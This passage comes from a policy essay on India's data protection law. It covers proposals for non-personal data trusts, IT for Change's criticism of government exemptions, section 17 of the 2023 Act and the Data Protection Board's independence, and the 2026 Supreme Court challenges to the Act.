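Nigam also warned that companies build data businesses partly because exclusive data gives them an advantage. Singh and Gurumurthy's limited periods of exclusivity address this concern better than the December draft, which let companies recover only the cost of processing. But access to data may help competition less than Singh and Gurumurthy hoped. Nigam observed that a new online shop with Amazon's sales data would still lack the company's logistics and established network of users.

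### The state as trustee

A government trustee may want the data for its own purposes, which Joshi and Ruhaak identified as a conflict of interest. The December draft, for example, suggests Bengaluru's Directorate of Urban Land Transport as a possible trustee for traffic data that the directorate would itself use. Nigam called it "a folly" to assume that the state can stand in for communities generally. According to The Quint, when journalists asked about the government's wide access under the July draft, the committee's chair, Kris Gopalakrishnan, replied that companies would have to share raw data with the government too, as custodian or trustee.

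Singh and Gurumurthy offered some protection through an independent National Data Trust and a requirement that local trustees act through a "legitimately constituted body". The December draft let non-profits serve as trustees, gave every trustee a duty of care and required a way for the community to complain. But the Authority could not have reviewed data requests made for a sovereign purpose, including crime mapping and law enforcement. Those requests could combine personal and non-personal data, and the police could make them directly to the company even if the trustee was a non-profit.

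The order of reforms therefore matters. Mozilla's *India’s ambitious non personal data report should put privacy first* argued that India should pass a strong data protection law and reform government surveillance before regulating non-personal data. The case for waiting is strongest for data about people. Data on road surfaces or rainfall carries much less risk, so a city could start with that.

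### From the 2021 text to voluntary sharing

Because the boundary between personal and non-personal data is blurred, the joint parliamentary committee rejected the advice to keep two separate laws. But the non-personal data committee had a good reason for wanting separate regulators. One would prevent harm to individuals and the other would promote the use of data, and a single regulator might compromise on preventing harm in order to promote use.

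Industry opposed the wider scope. At an online event held by the Consumer Unity & Trust Society (CUTS) in July 2022, Vidushi Sinha of CUTS warned that it could overburden the new regulator, and a representative of the software association NASSCOM asked for voluntary sharing instead. Inc42's *Final Draft Of Data Protection Bill Likely To Skip Aspects of Non-Personal* (2022) reports that Singh called for more "conceptual clarity" on the definition and scope of non-personal data before any legislation, but does not explain what he found unclear. The remark is striking because Singh was a member of the committee, which had revised its definition in December 2020 to clarify it. At the CUTS event, Ritesh Pandey, a member of the joint committee, predicted that the final Bill would leave non-personal data out.

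The prediction proved correct, and the 2023 Act gives Bengaluru no power to demand anonymised trip records. The Act's duties will apply to records that still identify passengers, but it contains no separate offence of re-identification like the one IT for Change proposed.

India has apparently not enacted the separate law that the committee recommended. By late 2026 the government was pursuing data sharing through sectoral schemes and contracts. In October the power ministry was preparing a framework to standardize scattered electricity data, according to Business Standard's *National electricity data sharing norms to be launched soon* (2026). In late October the information technology ministry launched a handbook on sharing data to train artificial intelligence. Business Standard's *MeitY launches DEPA handbook to enable secure data sharing for AI training* (2026) describes a system of contractual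 permissions and controlled computing environments in which institutions keep control of their data.

Business Standard's *India proposes framework to unlock data for AI training, protect privacy* (2026) reports that a draft of the framework put the potential gain at $500 billion by 2030. Such a system could work well for hospitals that want to pool records for research. But Singh and Gurumurthy's objection to voluntary sharing still applies to companies whose advantage depends on exclusive data. A ride-hailing company, for example, could decline to take part.

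## Government exemptions and the independence of the regulator

Suppose a state's police set up an intelligence unit to prevent riots. The unit combines street camera footage with vehicle records, phone locations and welfare files to list likely rioters. One resident is on the list only because he shares a name with someone else. Whether he has any remedy depends on how far the data protection law exempts government agencies and whether the regulator is independent of the government.

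The 2018 article in The Hindu, reprinted by IT for Change, relies on the courts and a data protection authority with constitutional status to keep state agencies in check, because the state both protects privacy and threatens it.

India already has bodies of this rank, such as the Election Commission. Parliament can abolish an ordinary regulator by passing a law, but abolishing the Election Commission would require a constitutional amendment, which needs at least two-thirds of those voting in each house. Constitutional rank does not determine who picks the members, and the government chose them for most of the Election Commission's history. A constitutional authority also could not help the resident if Parliament had exempted the police unit from the law that the authority enforces. The article does not resolve either issue.

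### The 2020 submission

IT for Change addressed government exemptions and the regulator's independence in its February 2020 submission on the 2019 Bill, which it made on behalf of the organisation, not Singh personally. Clause 35 of the Bill let the central government exempt any government agency from all or part of the law. IT for Change wanted Parliament to delete the clause, warning that it would leave the authorities free to be "arbitrary and whimsical". The organisation would have kept a narrower exemption in clause 36, which covered work such as criminal investigation, with limits on purpose, proportionality and retention.

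It also called for deleting clause 86, which let the government issue directions to the Data Protection Authority, because the scope of those directions was too broad and ambiguous. If clause 86 had stayed, a government that had lost the power to exempt the police unit might have tried to direct the regulator to leave the unit alone.

Clause 12 let state bodies process personal data without consent for certain functions, such as providing benefits. IT for Change did not want the executive alone to decide when this was justified. It asked that such processing be proportionate to a legitimate aim pursued under a law.

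IT for Change wanted clause 42 to restore the selection committee from the 2018 draft, which included a judge and an expert of repute. The judge would make the committee independent, and the expert would help it weigh technical matters. The organisation also proposed that clause 49 require the Authority to be transparent, as the laws governing India's telecom and airport-charges regulators do.

The submission raised similar concerns about exemptions that had little to do with the police. Clause 38 let the Authority exempt research from every provision of the law, and IT for Change wanted some basic rights to still apply. It asked for more safeguards when employers process workers' data without consent under clause 13. It also asked for the deletion of clause 14(2), which listed "reasonable purposes" for processing without consent, including running search engines and using publicly available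 data. The Bill did not explain why it included these two purposes, and IT for Change thought both terms were vague.

IT for Change also wanted to keep the law to its subject, and thought that rules on verifying social media users belonged in a law on online content. It was more willing to trust the executive on biometric data. Its redraft of clause 92 would have allowed companies to process any type the government had notified, provided they followed the law.

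### The exemption and the regulator in five versions

| Version | Exemption for security | Main condition | Choice of regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 draft | From most duties | A law must authorise the processing, which must be necessary and proportionate | Selection committee with a judge and an expert |
| 2019 Bill | From any or all provisions | "Necessary or expedient"; the order must set out safeguards and oversight | Selection committee of three senior civil servants |
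| 2021 text | As in the 2019 Bill | The procedure must also be "fair, just, reasonable, and proportionate" | The same three, plus the Attorney General, an expert and two heads of public institutes |
| 2022 draft | From any or all provisions | A listed ground, such as public order | Left to the government |
| 2023 Act | From the whole Act | A listed ground, such as public order | The government, under rules it makes |

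The 2018 draft was less strict than it looks. According to PRS Legislative Research, the Srikrishna committee thought that agencies working on national security or crime should have to process data fairly and keep it secure, but be exempt from the law's other duties. It expected a separate law to impose any limits on what they collected and how long they kept it. Even the most protective of the five versions therefore relied on a law that Parliament never passed.

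The 2019 Bill weakened the test by adding the word "expedient". An exemption can be expedient because it saves an agency trouble, whereas the *Puttaswamy* judgment requires an intrusion to be necessary. According to PRS Legislative Research's *Joint Parliamentary Committee Report Summary*, the joint parliamentary committee accepted that the government might misuse the clause and responded by adding the four adjectives in the table. The Quint's *Why Is the JPC Report on the Personal Data Protection Bill Being Criticised?* argues that the committee added no safeguards. That is a little harsh, but the adjectives applied only to the procedure an exempted agency would follow, and the government would still have decided which agencies to exempt.

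Section 17(2)(a) of the 2023 Act drops even the requirement to set out safeguards and oversight. It also exempts the central government's processing of data it receives from a notified agency. The wording leaves some doubt about how much of an agency's work is exempt. If the phrase "in the interests of" public order and the other listed grounds describes the agency's processing, its payroll would still be subject to the Act. If the phrase describes the government's reason for notifying the agency, everything the agency does might be exempt.

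### The police unit under both tests

IT for Change's submission was about the 2019 Bill, so comparing its test with the 2023 Act does not show how the organisation reacted to the Act. Under that test, the police unit could probably follow named suspects for a few weeks before a march if a law authorised it and the unit deleted the records afterwards. The unit would struggle to justify keeping a permanent file on everyone in the city, or using welfare records that people had supplied to get food rations.

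Section 17 does not ask those questions. Once it takes effect, the central government could notify the unit in the interests of public order, and nothing in the Act would then limit the size of the list or how long the unit kept it. Even without a notification, section 17(1)(c) would free the unit from most duties, because it processes data to prevent offences. The official text on India Code gives these results:

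| Duty or right | Ordinary state body | Police preventing or investigating an offence | Notified agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep data secure | Yes | Yes | No |
| Report a data breach | Yes | No | No |
| Keep data accurate if it affects decisions about people | Yes | No | No |
| Respond to grievances | Yes | No | No |
| Delete data that is no longer needed | No | No | No |
| Let people see and correct data collected without their consent | No | No | No |

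The last row matters most to the resident. Deleting section 17 would make the police responsible for the list's accuracy, and he could complain to the Data Protection Board if he somehow learned of the mistake. Notification also removes the police's duty to keep the list secure, which they would otherwise still have. Even without section 17, he could not see his file, because sections 11 and 12 give people a right to see and correct their data only if they consented to its processing, and he never consented to being on a list of rioters.

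The Act does not meet IT for Change's request on clause 12 either. Section 7(c) lets the state process data without consent to perform a function under any law, which satisfies part of the request, but the section does not require proportionality. It also allows such processing in the interest of national security, and there it does not mention a law. Section 7(b) covers benefits and services, and lets the state draw on any official database notified by the central government. In the Act's example, when a woman signs up for maternity benefits, the government may use her data to check whether she is eligible for other benefits.

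The Srikrishna committee's reason for dispensing with consent here was that someone who needs a benefit only the state provides cannot really refuse consent. PRS Legislative Research, writing about the 2022 draft, accepted this but asked why the same rule should cover state-owned banks and telecom companies, whose customers can go elsewhere. The Act still frees state bodies from the duty to delete data. If a state-owned bank counts as a state body, it could keep a former customer's records indefinitely, while a private bank would have to delete them once no law required it to keep them.

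### Who appoints the regulator

If the resident did complain about the police, the regulator would have to rule against part of the state. Under the 2019 Bill, the Cabinet Secretary and the secretaries for legal affairs and information technology were to choose the Authority's members. The Centre for Internet and Society also objected that the Bill had reduced the Authority's powers relative to the central government's. The joint parliamentary committee's additions to the selection panel would have brought in outside knowledge, but they did not restore the judge, and one of them, the Attorney General, is the government's chief lawyer.

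The 2022 draft let the government decide even how long the Board's members served and how they could be removed. The 2023 Act improves on this by setting a two-year term, listing grounds for removal and entitling a member to a hearing first. But the government still appoints the members and decides how many there are and whether to reappoint them. Two years is short for a member who may have to investigate ministries. This arrangement is hard to reconcile with the Act's statement that the Board "shall function as an independent body".

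On paper, the Board is freer than the 2019 Bill's Authority in another way, because the Act has no equivalent of clause 86. However, the government can use section 36 to require the Board to give it information.

### A strong state and a restrained one

The joint parliamentary committee defended the exemption by comparing it to the reasonable restrictions that Indian law already places on individual liberty. It also wanted the law's long title to mention the "interest and security of the State", because it believed that national sovereignty and state interests should limit digital privacy. Goyal, Somayajula and colleagues (2022), in *Referencer on the JPC's recommendations for the Personal Data Protection Bill, 2019*, thought the addition unnecessary because the Bill's clauses already contained the exceptions. They also recorded seven notes of dissent to the committee's report, mostly about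 the exemptions for government agencies.

A stronger practical argument for exemptions is that police can hardly ask a suspect for consent to watch him, or notify him that they have begun. This justifies keeping the unit's work secret from the people on its list, but not freeing the unit from the duty to keep the list secure or from oversight by a regulator that could inspect it in private.

British intelligence agencies can work in secret and still be subject to outside control. According to PRS Legislative Research, British data protection law has similar exemptions for national security, but a separate statute, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, governs the bulk use of personal datasets by intelligence and law enforcement agencies. A minister must obtain a judicial commissioner's approval before issuing a warrant, the agency must show that the action is necessary and proportionate, and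 the law limits how long it can keep the data. In *PUCL v. Union of India* (1996), India's Supreme Court required comparable safeguards for intercepting communications, but they do not cover a police database built from camera footage and welfare files.

Singh's side of the debate also worried about a weak state. The 2018 article warns that without effective national law, the most powerful corporations and governments will rule digital societies by default. It calls for balancing the interests of a "transnational global elite" against those of people who depend on precarious local economies. On this view, limiting the Indian state's access to data does not make people free, because Google and the American government still have access.

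In *Data sovereignty, of whom?*, a policy brief from the Internet Democracy Project, Kovacs and Ranganathan object that the state and its people are not the same. They read *Puttaswamy* as placing sovereignty in the people, who entrust only part of it to the state. Official policy instead treats the state as sovereign over data, so power passes from foreign companies to the government and Indian business. They note that Reliance Jio, a large Indian telecom company, adopted the language of "data colonialism" to promote local data storage that would serve its own interests.

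They also reject the idea that data is a resource separate from the people it describes. They cite Aadhaar, which failed to match some people's fingerprints and so prevented them from collecting food rations. There were reports of starvation deaths. For these people, a faulty record was closer to a physical injury than to a misuse of property. Yet section 17(1)(a) of the Act lifts the duty of accuracy when processing is necessary to enforce a legal right or claim. PRS Legislative Research warned that the same exemption in the 2022 draft could apply to claims under the national food security law.

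The objection is persuasive against official policy. It applies only partly to the 2018 article, which argues for restraining the state's power but does not address what should happen if the restraints come late. Kovacs and Ranganathan value people's freedom to keep their data abroad, but this would do little for the resident, because most of the police unit's data comes from Indian cameras and government files. He needs limits on what the police can do with data they already hold.

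### The challenges in the Supreme Court

Several petitioners have asked the Supreme Court to impose such limits. In February 2026 Venkatesh Nayak, a right-to-information campaigner, challenged the exemptions for investigating offences and for notified agencies. According to Supreme Court Observer's *Constitutionality of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2026), he argues that they permit a "surveillance regime" without safeguards or review. He also challenges section 36 and a rule that lets the government stop a company from telling people it has handed over their data.

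The petition's complaint about the Board resembles IT for Change's complaint about clause 42. *SC Hears Petitions Challenging DPDP Act Provisions Diluting the RTI*, a note by the law firm Fox Mandal, explains that the central government dominates the committees that select the Board's members, even though the government is likely to be a party to cases before the Board. Nayak argues that this violates the separation of powers, since the Board acts much like a court. In another petition, Geeta Seshu and a co-petitioner describe the Act as a retreat from both *Puttaswamy* and the Srikrishna committee's report.

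The government could argue that section 17 removes duties but gives no agency a power to collect data, so the police would still need another law to justify their surveillance cameras. This argument is weaker for national security, because section 7(c) seems to allow processing for that purpose without another law. The constitutional right to privacy would still bind a notified agency, but a resident cannot go to court over a list he does not know exists.

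Most of the argument in court has been about a different provision, section 44(3), which amended the Right to Information Act, 2005. Citizens can request government records under that Act. Officials could previously withhold personal information if it was unrelated to public activity or if disclosing it would be an unwarranted invasion of privacy, but they had to consider whether the public interest justified disclosure. The amended clause exempts "information which relates to personal information". Petitioners say that officials could use it to hide misconduct by naming the person responsible. Section 8(2) of the 2005 Act still allows disclosure in the public interest, though Nayak argues that this does not solve the problem. The amendment has been in force since November 2025, which may be why it has received more attention than section 17.

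On 16 February the Court asked the government to respond and referred the first three petitions to a larger bench. One of them asks it to strike down the whole Act (Jain, *'Some Creases To Be Ironed Out,' Supreme Court Refers Pleas*, 2026). The Court refused to suspend the challenged provisions because it was unwilling to "thwart a regime introduced by Parliament" before hearing the case (Rediff, *SC to hear pleas against Digital Personal Data Protection Act*, 2026). At a hearing on 7 August, when the government had still not filed its reply, the judges asked whether a law could ban the disclosure of personal information outright.

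In late October the Court took up another petition and listed it with the others for 17 November, as Deccan Chronicle's *SC Notice to Centre on Plea Challenging Data Protection Law* (2026) reported. Hindustan Times' *Data protection law challenge* (2026) adds that the Court asked the government to respond to a new request to suspend the challenged provisions. Suspending section 17 would have no immediate effect, because the exemption and the duties it would free the police from both begin on the same day in May 2027.
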